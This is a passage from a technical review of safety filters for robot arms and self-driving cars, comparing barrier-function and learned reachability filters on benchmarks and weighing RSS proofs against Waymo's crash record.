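which is zero at both obstacles and 0.25 halfway between them. At y = 0.2, h is 0.16 and its slope is 0.6. With α = 2 and distances in metres, the robot may therefore approach the nearer obstacle at up to 0.32/0.6, or about 0.53 m/s. A single function of this kind covers obstacles of any number and shape, and nobody has to name them. The software does have to remove from the map any objects the robot is supposed to touch.

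The filter applies the barrier condition at hundreds of points spread over the arm's surface. It enlarges the obstacles by the spacing between points to cover the gaps. When the gripper closes on an object, the filter adds points around that object too. Solving the equation at 1 cm resolution throughout a cube 2.4 m wide takes 262 milliseconds per update, which is too slow for moving obstacles. Wilkinson and colleagues use 3 cm for most of the space and 1 cm around the task, which cuts the time to 8.5 milliseconds.

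VLPSA raised collision avoidance on SafeLIBERO from 23.1% to 91.2%. Without the extra points for held objects, it reached only 76.7%.

Two other recent filters also protect more than the hand. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and tracks one named hazard as it moves. *WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and the held object, using smooth distance functions for each part. The table gives the results for stationary obstacles. Each cell shows the percentage of episodes without a collision, then the percentage in which the robot completed its task.

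| Test of | π0.5 without a filter | AEGIS in the same test | New filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | 17.1 / 57.8 | 68.9 / 67.5 | – |
| Attention-guided filter | 17.7 / 56.4 | 79.2 / 70.4 (simplified version) | 72.6 / 69.3 |
| VLPSA | 23.1 / 49.1 | 73.0 / 68.1 | 91.2 / 55.5 |
| Five-ellipsoid filter | 16.6 / 60.0 | 69.3 / 64.9 | 73.0 / 60.3 |
| WBAG | 21.3 / 58.6 | 70.9 / 62.3 | 97.4 / 60.1 |

Only figures in the same row are comparable. The benchmark's original code counts a collision when the obstacle moves by more than 1 mm. Zhen and colleagues allow 1 cm but watch every object that the task doesn't require the robot to touch. Wilkinson and colleagues count a collision if there is a recorded contact and the visible shapes overlap, or if the obstacle moves without a recorded contact. They also changed the criteria for completing a task and ran the controllers at 100 Hz instead of 20 Hz.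 WBAG's 97.4% therefore doesn't show that it is safer than VLPSA.

The tests also differ in how much information the filters get from outside their own perception. Wilkinson and colleagues identified the correct obstacle for AEGIS, and Zhen and colleagues specified which objects the task involved for their filter. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026), which builds the constraint into the way the VLA generates its actions, takes even the obstacles' positions from the simulator. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter had to identify and locate its hazard from simulated camera images. This test is harder and more realistic, which may partly explain the filter's lower score.

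VLPSA had a third as many collisions as AEGIS but completed fewer tasks. In a home, a failed task is still better than a collision that breaks something. VLPSA and AEGIS completed about the same share of tasks without a collision, 52.1% and 54.4%. VLPSA did worst on tasks that required picking out a particular object, completing 39.0% of them compared with 68.2% for AEGIS. Sometimes the policy repeatedly directed the arm to pick up an object that the filter prevented it from touching.

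### What the AEGIS theorem assumes

Hu and colleagues prove that the end effector will not collide with the obstacle if the safety assessment is accurate, the point-cloud filtering is precise, and the obstacle representation is complete. The proof applies the barrier argument above to two ellipsoids. Satisfying the three conditions is much harder than proving the result.

The safety assessment is accurate only if the vision-language model has named the right object. In one of Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests, a plausible but wrong name led the filter to guard a different object in six of 624 episodes. The theorem also covers only one obstacle, so a correct name is not enough when there is more than one.

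The conditions on the point cloud require the ellipsoid to contain the entire obstacle, but cameras capture only the surfaces that face them. To remove stray measurements, AEGIS also discards the 20% of points farthest from the object's centre, which could include most of the handle if the object is a saucepan.

The proof also assumes that the two ellipsoids start apart, the obstacle stays still, and the arm moves exactly as commanded. The first two conditions again depend on perception, and the third depends on the motors and their controller. The theorem therefore applies to the real scene only if perception supplies the right obstacle, its full shape and its current position. The filter removes the need to trust the VLA but requires trust in a vision-language model and an object detector, which are also trained networks that nobody has verified.

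### How collisions still happen

Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions to misidentified obstacles, inaccurate positions and underestimated shapes. Some also involved parts of the arm that the filter did not protect. Better perception would probably solve only part of the problem. When Agarwal and Raghunathan gave their filter the exact shape and position of a stationary hazard, the share of episodes with a collision fell from 25.2% to 14.4%. Their filter does not protect the elbow or upper arm and ignores held objects, which could explain some of the remaining collisions.

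Sometimes no command satisfies all the constraints, for instance when obstacles approach from two sides. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter then carries out the VLA's original command, which leaves the robot without protection. Park and colleagues stop the arm instead. Zhen and colleagues let the filter violate the constraints at a heavy penalty, which keeps the correction as safe as possible, but their proof no longer covers these cases.

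Picking something up creates a similar gap. Once grasped, the object counts as part of the robot instead of the scene, but it is still touching the table. A position that was safe for the empty gripper can therefore be unsafe for the gripper and object together. Zhen and colleagues state that their theorem holds before and after the grasp, but not during the change from one to the other. Wilkinson and colleagues rely on the barrier condition to make h increase when it is negative. If h = −0.01 m and α = 2, h must rise at a rate of at least 0.02 m/s, so the filter moves the object away from the table. This recovery is sensible, but it starts from a state that the safety theorem excludes.

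Even with perfect simulated sensors, VLPSA had collisions in 8.8% of episodes. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, some obstacles were never in view, and some held objects slipped in the gripper. The simulator also contributed, because its invisible collision shapes can be larger than the objects on screen, and touching one could disturb the arm so that it no longer followed its commands.

### Centimetres of error, and tests on real arms

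The VLPSA guarantee holds only if the map shows obstacles at least as large as they really are. Wilkinson and colleagues use safety margins to deal with sensor errors. One margin creates a blind zone around the arm, where the software ignores measurements close to the arm's surface, with 2 cm added for motion and noise, so that the filter doesn't mistake the arm for an obstacle and try to dodge it. An object already in this zone at the start could go unnoticed. Fast obstacles are another limitation, because the robot updates its safety function 40 times a second and a hand moving at 1 m/s travels 2.5 cm between updates. The paper explains these limits but does not measure how many collisions an error of a given size would cause.

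Agarwal and Raghunathan tested how position errors affect their filter by shifting the hazard's ellipsoid. With a shift of 25 mm, the filter kept 92% of its reduction in collisions, and with 50 mm it kept 73%. When they instead moved the hazard by 50 mm and left the ellipsoid in place, the filter kept only 28%. The centre of the ellipsoid was typically 21 mm off for stationary hazards, but almost 50 mm off when the filter tracked a moving one. Small errors therefore seem tolerable when nothing on the tabletop moves, but the filter loses most of its protective effect if an obstacle moves a few centimetres undetected.

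VLPSA has also worked on a real Franka FR3 arm, with two laser scanners and two stereo cameras. Wilkinson and colleagues trained π0.5 on 430 demonstrations of putting a banana in a bowl, none of which included obstacles. On a cluttered table, the unfiltered policy completed the task but hit several objects, while the filtered one completed it without hitting any. In another trial, the arm successfully moved the banana twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. These trials show that the system runs fast enough on real hardware, but they don't establish how often it fails.

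Agarwal and Raghunathan report counts for a small SO-101 arm on four tasks. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 trials with the filter and 11 of 16 without it, and it completed the task in 11 trials with the filter and 13 without. The filter clearly reduced contact, but with only 16 trials, the true contact rate with the filter could be anywhere from about 4% to 46%.

### Safe but lost

A filter can keep the robot safe but stop it from finishing the task. Hu and colleagues noticed that AEGIS sometimes caused a distribution shift by lifting the arm higher than it usually was in the training data, after which the VLA behaved erratically and never got back to the target. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests on stationary hazards, the share of episodes in which the robot avoided the hazard but failed the task rose from 1.5% without a filter to 21.9% with the wider protection.

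*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains that issuing actions in chunks makes a VLA's motion smoother but means it replans less often, so it is slow to react to such corrections. Agarwal and Raghunathan's policy issues ten actions at a time, at 20 actions a second, so half a second can pass before it receives an observation of where the filter has moved the arm.

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by changing the demonstrations. They trained two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer with a real Franka arm. In every test, an obstacle blocked the direct path. Each policy learned from 200 demonstrations per task. Fifty were always ordinary, and the other 150 were either more ordinary demonstrations, movements along curved or offset paths with nothing in the way, or movements over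 or around an obstacle.

The table shows how often the robot completed the task without a collision, in 20 trials for each combination.

| Extra demonstrations | Filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths | Yes | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Avoiding obstacles | Yes | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

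Without a filter, the robot hit the obstacle every time. The filter prevented every collision, but π0.5 then failed at almost everything until it was trained on more varied demonstrations. In most cases, varied paths helped nearly as much as training with obstacles, and they don't require anyone to predict what the obstacles will be. Huang and colleagues also mixed obstacle-avoiding sponge demonstrations with ordinary drawer demonstrations. This raised safe completion of the drawer task from 5% to 65%, so the skill carried over at least between these two simple tasks.

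The filter had no collisions in the 240 trials in this table. By the 3/n rule of thumb, the true collision rate in such trials could be as high as about 1.3%. The filter follows the design of AEGIS, which had collisions in about 30% of SafeLIBERO episodes. The difference probably comes from the set-up, since most of Huang and colleagues' tests had one obstacle that was easy to identify.

### Training safety into the model

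The alternative is to train the VLA itself to avoid harm. SafeVLA does this with constrained reinforcement learning, in which the policy practises in many dangerous situations and learns to

maximise the expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

where the cost measures unsafe behaviour and d is a limit. Such a policy can choose a safe route from the start instead of having a filter push it off course, and it can also learn about hazards that have no simple shape. However, the limit applies to an average. If each collision costs 1 and d is 0.01 per episode, the policy may collide once in a hundred episodes, and the constraint doesn't limit how often it collides in a kitchen unlike those it trained in.

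Training for task success alone does not produce safe behaviour. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) tested 15 policies that completed over 90% of LIBERO tasks and found that they broke a safety rule in 18% to 28% of runs. Training for safety requires suitable data. *SafeDojo* (2026), for instance, uses 1,500 recorded runs for each group of SafeLIBERO tasks, half of them with collisions. According to *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), more varied data makes VLAs safer but does not fully solve the problem.

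Huang and colleagues tested the two approaches separately by switching off the filter for the π0.5 policies in the sponge task. The policy trained on varied paths avoided the obstacle in 80% of trials, and the one trained to avoid obstacles did so in 65%. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50% and 35%. With the filter on, both policies avoided every collision. Better training therefore did not replace the filter, though it did make the filter less disruptive.

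## Spills, knives and hot pans: safety filters for hazards without a formula

The filters for VLAs keep the arm away from obstacles, but a household robot can do damage without hitting one. If it pours coffee too fast, the cup overflows. If it pulls a mug out of a full cupboard too quickly, other dishes fall out and break. VLPSA ignores objects that the robot is supposed to touch, so it would not stop the arm from handling the mug roughly.

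Nobody can list in advance every accident a robot might cause, especially in a kitchen with a child in it. This is the specification problem, and even a single hazard can be very hard to express as a formula. A formula for "don't spill the sweets" would need the position of every sweet in the bag, as well as equations for how the soft bag, the sweets and the gripper push on each other. People can recognise a spill in a photograph immediately, so *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces the formula with labelled pictures. Other researchers let the user state the rule in words.

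### From recognising a failure to preventing it

A filter that recognises a spill only once it has happened is too late. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, named after an equation from physics, finds the states from which a failure can no longer be avoided. It starts from a margin function l(x), which is negative if state x is a failure. The value function V(x) is the worst margin the system will ever have from x onwards if it always takes the best possible action. It satisfies

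V(x) = min( l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) )

where f(x, u) is the next state after action u. The worst margin is either the present one or the worst one after the best next action, whichever is smaller.

Suppose a bag of sweets can be steady, swinging or spilled. The margin is 1 in the first two states and −1 when the bag has spilled. A gentle lift keeps a steady bag steady, a sharp pull makes it swing, and a swinging bag spills whatever the robot does. To find V, start with V = l and apply the equation repeatedly:

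V(swinging) = min(1, −1) = −1
V(steady) = min(1, max(1, −1)) = 1

V is negative for the swinging bag, although nothing has fallen out yet. The steady bag is safe because the robot can still lift it gently. For the mobile robot that brakes at 4 m/s², V is the gap minus the braking distance. If it is moving at 2 m/s with a margin of 0.4 m to a pallet, V is −0.1 m, so the robot will hit the pallet.

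V also provides the monitor and the backup for a Simplex system. The monitor accepts an action if V stays above a small threshold, and the backup takes the action that leads to the highest V. Because the backup comes from the same calculation as the monitor, engineers don't have to design it by hand, as they did with the recovery manoeuvre in Auto GCAS.

The traditional way to compute V is to divide the states into a grid and update every cell until the values stop changing. A gripper's position and velocity take up six dimensions, and with 100 points in each, the grid has

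100⁶ = 10¹² cells

At four bytes per cell, the grid for a gripper in an empty room takes up 4 terabytes. Adding one loose object with its own position and velocity squares the number of cells. Grids therefore can't handle a bag of sweets, even if someone had the equations.

### Computing the value inside a world model

Nakamura and colleagues use a learned world model instead of equations. Its encoder compresses camera images and the robot's joint positions into a latent, a list of numbers. Another part predicts the next latent from the current one and an action. People label recorded images as failures or not, and a classifier trained on these labels serves as the margin function. Reinforcement learning then finds an approximate V by trying out actions in the world model, so the robot doesn't have to spill anything during this training. Nakamura and colleagues call the result a latent safety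 filter.

They first checked it on a simulated car that has to avoid a circular obstacle. The car's state has only three dimensions, so they could also compute V on a grid. They chose 250 starting states from which the grid solution keeps the car safe. The latent filter's backup, which received only images and the car's heading, kept it safe from 240 of them. A learned backup that received the car's exact state kept it safe from 246, so working from images made little difference in this case.

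In the next test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. The table gives the results of 50 trials for each filter. The risk filters estimate the chance of a future failure and intervene when it exceeds a threshold.

| Filter | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
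| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk filter, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk filter, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

In one recorded unsafe run, the classifier detected a failure at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

The hardware test used a Franka arm and an open bag of Skittles. Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, of which 1,000 contained random movements, 150 showed the arm lifting the bag safely, and 150 showed it spilling Skittles. They then trained a deliberately bad policy on demonstrations that lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed to prevent spills. With an open bag, this policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 trials without the filter, often losing most of the bag, and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills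 were a single Skittle each. A good policy spilled one Skittle in 15 trials both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't interfere with it.

This is a large improvement, but with only 15 trials, the true spill rate with the filter could be from about 8% to 55%. The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder handled the new appearance but that the world model could not predict how the new bags would move.

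They also note that the filter can prevent only outcomes the world model can predict, so the training data has to include some failures. Researchers can safely record a robot spilling sweets, but nobody can collect 150 recordings of a robot scalding a child, and a world model trained on simulated scaldings would be only as good as the simulation.

### Rules given in words

A latent safety filter trained to prevent spills doesn't guard against other hazards until someone labels new images and retrains it. A nurse can't retrain the filter, but she can tell a delivery robot to be quiet around a patient's bed. In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) built a filter for mobile robots that accepts such instructions while the robot is running.

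A language model, GPT-4o, turns the sentence into a form with five fields: the type of rule, the object, the distance to keep, the maximum speed and the maximum turning rate. Two image-recognition networks find the object, and a depth camera locates it. At each step, the filter simulates 50 random sequences of actions, picks the one with the largest worst-case margin, and tries variations on it. This gives a rough estimate of V for the next few moments, which is enough for a robot that can stop quickly. Because the filter recalculates V at each step, a new rule takes effect without any training.

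Feng and colleagues tested each instruction in five simulated runs and compared their filter with one that only avoids collisions.

| Type of rule | Example | Obeyed the rule | Also reached the goal safely | Collision filter obeyed the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not beneath | Avoid going beneath the table | 100% | 92% | 80% |
| Distance | Keep 0.25 m away from cars | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Speed | Move slowly near the sofa | 93% | 90% | 17% |
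| Combined | Avoid the table and move slowly on the carpet | 93% | 73% | 33% |
| Vague warning | Fruits can fall from the trees | 100% | 60% | 0% |

These figures are probably optimistic, because the simulated robot had perfect sensors and nothing around it moved. In one trial in a real office, the robot followed the instruction not to go under a standing desk, while the collision filter let it take that shortcut. The language model filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight, which is much safer than misunderstanding a rule.

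The main limitation is that the form has fields for where the robot may go and how fast, but none for keeping soup from spilling or handing over a knife handle first. Engineers can add fields, but they must write a margin function for each one, which was the original problem. Feng and colleagues also give no formal guarantee that the robot stays safe, because the filter checks only a short way ahead and could miss a safe sequence of actions.

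### One learned filter for many rules

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, do not use the form. They train a single network to estimate V from π0.5's internal representation of the camera images, the robot's joint positions and the rule. The same scene can then have a high value under "avoid the milk box" and a low one under "avoid the wine bottle". They considered a separate filter necessary because safety rules in a VLA's instructions can have little effect on its actions.

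They tested the filter only in simulation, with 50 scenes per task. When the arm had to move a block past forbidden objects, the filter reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 76% to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. The filter did worse at wiping a table, where that share fell only from 84% to 72% and the arm wiped away 6% of the dirt instead of 62%. It did better at stacking three blocks in a prescribed order, where the unfiltered controller always reached for the wrong block. With the filter, the arm picked the right blocks in 80% of episodes and finished the stack in 52%.

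Vision is only part of the difficulty. Tabbara and colleagues also trained a version that received the exact positions of all objects, and it still had collisions in 46% of the block-moving episodes. Learning V for several rules at once seems hard even with perfect perception.

The filter responded to the rule it was given rather than avoiding every object. In one test, the controller steered the arm towards either the forbidden object or a permitted one. The arm touched the forbidden object in 26% of runs and the permitted one in 74%. Tabbara and colleagues then replaced the objects with ones the filter had not been trained on, such as a moka pot. The arm touched the forbidden object in 52% of these runs and the permitted one in 60%, so the filter hardly distinguished between them. The filter worked better with new block colours. It still chose correctly in 82% of episodes with three blocks,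 but with four blocks the new colours reduced this from 64% to 44%.

These rules all concern which object to avoid or pick up, so the simulator could compute the margins from distances. For spills or unstable stacks, we need another way to determine what counts as a failure. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether vision-language models could make this judgment. They showed eleven models 500 scenes, half of them failures, and asked whether the robot had disturbed an object it was supposed to leave alone.

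The best model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, was right 75.8% of the time. It labeled 95.2% of the safe scenes as safe but caught only 56.4% of the failures. GPT-5.5 caught 52.8%. Two other models scored 50% by calling every scene safe, which makes them useless as judges. RoboBrain2.0-32B caught 85.6% of the failures but raised a false alarm on almost two thirds of the safe scenes.

The test was hard because a single moment doesn't always show whether a bottle has moved. But a filter trained on the best model's answers would learn to treat nearly half of all failures as acceptable. Tabbara and colleagues therefore used the simulator's distances to train their filter, and suggest that vision-language models might for now help label training data. People could then check the labels before anyone relies on them.

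### Safe according to a learned model

Latent filters cover hazards that no geometric filter can, but their safety assurance is much weaker. The proof for the ground vehicle depends on assumptions that an engineer can read and measure, such as how hard the vehicle can brake. A latent filter depends on a world model and a classifier whose assumptions nobody can list. Nakamura and colleagues write that even a perfectly computed V would assure safety only with respect to the data used to train these two networks. In practice, their filter has no formal guarantee, because V is also approximated. The review *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes such filters as empirical safeguards.

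An empirical safeguard is still worth having against spilled sweets, because the alternative is usually no protection. But when boiling water could scald a child, relying on a safeguard that fails in a fifth of trials would be reckless. For such hazards, a robot also needs protection that doesn't depend on a learned prediction, such as a lid on the pan or a rule that keeps the robot out of the room.

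Some errors come from information the latent leaves out. As *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains, a safe state and an unsafe one can have the same latent, so the filter treats them alike. For example, a hot pan and a cold one can look identical to an ordinary camera. The filter would have to treat every pan as hot, or else let the robot put a hot one within a child's reach. More training on the same images could not fix this, so the robot would need another input, such as a temperature sensor.

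The world model's predictions can also be wrong. When Nakamura and colleagues trained one on data without right turns, the filter became too cautious and classified states as unsafe if the car had to turn right to escape. Missing data can also make a filter too permissive. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe a car that drives into a forbidden area missing from the training data. The world model predicted that the car would jump back to a safe place, so a filter based on this prediction would let it drive in.

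Their solution, UNISafe, treats uncertainty as a failure. Several small networks predict the next latent, and if their predictions differ by more than a threshold, the filter counts the result as unsafe and steers away from it. If the predictions for the backup action also differ too much, the robot stops and asks for help. In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block out of a stack, the failure rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with the original latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. On a real arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recordings in which a Jenga tower had collapsed. The tower collapsed again in 82% of the replays with the original filter and in 8% with UNISafe.

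UNISafe sets its threshold by conformal prediction, using only familiar situations. The resulting guarantee limits how often it treats a familiar situation as unfamiliar, but not how often it misses a danger. The networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated car on a slippery patch that made it go 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement stayed low until the car crashed. With a simulated arm, UNISafe intervened so often that the arm frequently stalled.

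Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the cameras show a moment later. If recent predictions have been poor, their filter evaluates V over a wider range of possible next latents and uses the lowest value. They tested this on a real arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, replaying recorded throws in 480 runs. When the world model received delayed images, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter.

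Their method also comes with a theorem, but it concerns prediction errors rather than spills. With the settings used on the real arm, it gives a 75% chance that the error falls outside the range considered in no more than 45% of time steps, plus an allowance that shrinks as the run gets longer. Even this assumes that new runs resemble the ones used for calibration, and the filter's own interventions can make them different. Cao and Bansal describe the method as reactive and claim no formal guarantee of safety. The filter starts each run at its most cautious, but once the predictions have been good for a while, it becomes more cautious again only after one has gone wrong, which may be too late to prevent a spill.

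## Robotaxis: a formal driving rule against a record of miles

Researchers have tested the filters for spills and other household hazards in at most about a thousand trials each. Robotaxis have a much larger track record. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, operates about 4,000 driverless cars in more than ten US cities and gives over 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

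Developers can argue that robotaxis are safe by proving that a car following a written driving rule causes no collisions, or by counting crashes and comparing the result with human drivers' record. The proof covers only the hazards included in the rule, while the crash count includes any hazard that hurts someone, but only as part of an average.

### A safe distance at motorway speed

No car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash, because a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) therefore sets the weaker goal that the car should never cause a crash. The three work at Mobileye, which develops self-driving and driver-assistance systems, and call their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

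RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into five rules. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It must not insist on its right of way, and it must be careful where its view is limited. If it can avoid a crash without causing another, it must do so. The first rule requires a minimum gap to the car in front:

d_min = v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

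If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. Here v_r is the rear car's speed and v_f is the front car's speed. The response time ρ is how long the rear car may take to start braking, and a is the most it may accelerate during that time. It must then brake at b_min or harder. The hardest braking it has to expect from the front car is b_max.

The first three terms are the same as in the ground vehicle's condition for speeding up. The fourth is a discount, because the car in front also needs some distance to stop. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². Then

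d_min = 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3 ≈ 79 m

The car may drive freely while the gap is larger than this. Once the gap is too small, the car has half a second before it must brake, and it must keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, provided that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. They also prove that if every car on a road with parallel lanes follows the rules for forward and sideways gaps, no cars collide. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) provides a machine-checked proof of the forward rule in KeYmaera X, and a way to turn the model into code to which the proof still applies.

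### Blameless collisions

The required gap depends heavily on the assumed values. If the rear car is guaranteed to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap shrinks from 79 m to 39 m. If rain halves the braking of both cars, the gap grows from 79 m to 143 m. The most cautious assumption is that the front car could stop instantly, but this requires a gap of 135 m even on a dry road, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider incompatible with normal traffic. They want regulators to set the values.

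Suppose the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² because a child has run into the road. A car following exactly 79 m behind could then hit it at about 9.5 m/s. Read literally, RSS makes the front car responsible because it braked harder than b_max. This might be an acceptable way to assign blame, but the people in both cars would still be hurt.

The rear car also needs to know how well it can brake on the current road. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) finds that road conditions vary so much that it is hard to guarantee safety without making the car too cautious. It suggests choosing parameters for one narrow set of conditions at a time, which leaves the risk that actual conditions fall outside that set.

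Finally, the proof assumes that the car has seen the other vehicles. The Mobileye team proposes detecting each object with at least two independent sensing systems. If each system missed a dangerous object once in 30,000 hours, both would miss one in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. This estimate holds only if their failures are independent, and thick fog or an unusual object could cause both to fail at once.

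### 275 million miles without a death

The alternative is to let the cars drive and count what happens. If deaths occur at random at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−λn). To reject the rate λ with 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

This is the 3/n rule of thumb, solved for the number of miles. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so

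n ≈ 3/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the same figure from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before cars went on sale, because existing fleets would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles.

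Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, which is close to that number, but the number assumes no deaths. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and was killed by another car, according to *Data*, a news article on Waymo's record in Phoenix. The formula counts deaths regardless of fault, so this one raises the required distance to about 4.74/λ, or 435 million miles. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

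Software updates make the count harder to interpret. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that after changing a single line of the planning software, testing has to start again from zero, because the change may have introduced a new fault. They don't think simulation solves this problem, because a simulator that correctly predicts one driving policy's crash rate may leave out the situation in which the next policy confuses other drivers.

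Strictly speaking they are right, and no company could meet the requirement. Their target is one death in a billion hours, which they equate with roughly 30 billion miles. At Waymo's average pace in the first half of 2026, driving that far would take about 150 years for each version of the software. In practice most updates probably leave most of the driving unchanged, so old miles are still evidence, but the formula can't be used to calculate how much weight to give them.

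### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they can be compared after fewer miles. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles (about 183 instead of 1,024), and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death (3 instead of 58). The table shows the main types of injury crash.

| Crash type | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
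|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The counts include crashes regardless of fault, so the 88 front-to-rear crashes include some in which another car hit a Waymo from behind. Neither RSS nor any other rule for how the Waymo drives could fully prevent those crashes.

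All the differences in the table are statistically significant at 95% confidence. If we treat the human benchmark as exact, three serious crashes are consistent with a true reduction of about 85% to 99%. For all injury crashes, the range is about 79% to 85%. These ranges account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark.

The benchmark comes from police reports and traffic volumes in the same counties. It covers passenger vehicles on similar roads, excluding motorways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police. That correction is a national estimate, but without it Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow.

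Critics object that the average human driver is too weak a benchmark, since it includes drunk drivers and old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts an insurance study that addressed the point about old cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Nobody has a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

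Another objection is that an empty car has no one in it to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag opens are also down by 82%, and airbags open whether or not anyone is inside.

Waymo's method has passed peer review, but the company calculates the updates itself. The best outside check is a July 2026 study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, IIHS reviewed 736 reported crashes of automated vehicles and kept only those a human driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

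The injury result agrees well with Waymo's, but the results vary by city. IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. It could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo had volunteered its mileage.

Pooling all software versions matters less for these results than for those on deaths. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that an earlier comparison over the first 7.1 million miles found an 80% reduction in injury crashes. The reduction has since stayed close to 80%, which it probably would not have done if updates had often made the cars much worse.

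### From a record to a safety case

A good driving record is evidence about past software, so a developer releasing a new version needs an argument that it will be safe too. A safety case can set out that argument. It starts with a claim, such as that the car poses no unreasonable risk in a certain city. The developer splits this into smaller claims about particular hazards, and supports each with evidence and a reason why the evidence is sufficient. Critics can then challenge a specific step.

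Waymo outlines its own version. It divides the possible hazards into groups, sets acceptance criteria, and tests each candidate release against them before the cars use it. The criteria cover the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and how the company runs the service. One source of evidence is a comparison with a model of a sober driver who is looking at the danger. Another is a simulation of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in which Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

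The record of miles later serves as a test of the approval process. If releases that passed have been safe on the road, that is a reason to trust the process with the next one. This is a sensible way to handle updates, because the process can stay the same when the software changes. But it gives little protection against hazards for which the approval criteria are missing or wrong.

### Driving past school buses

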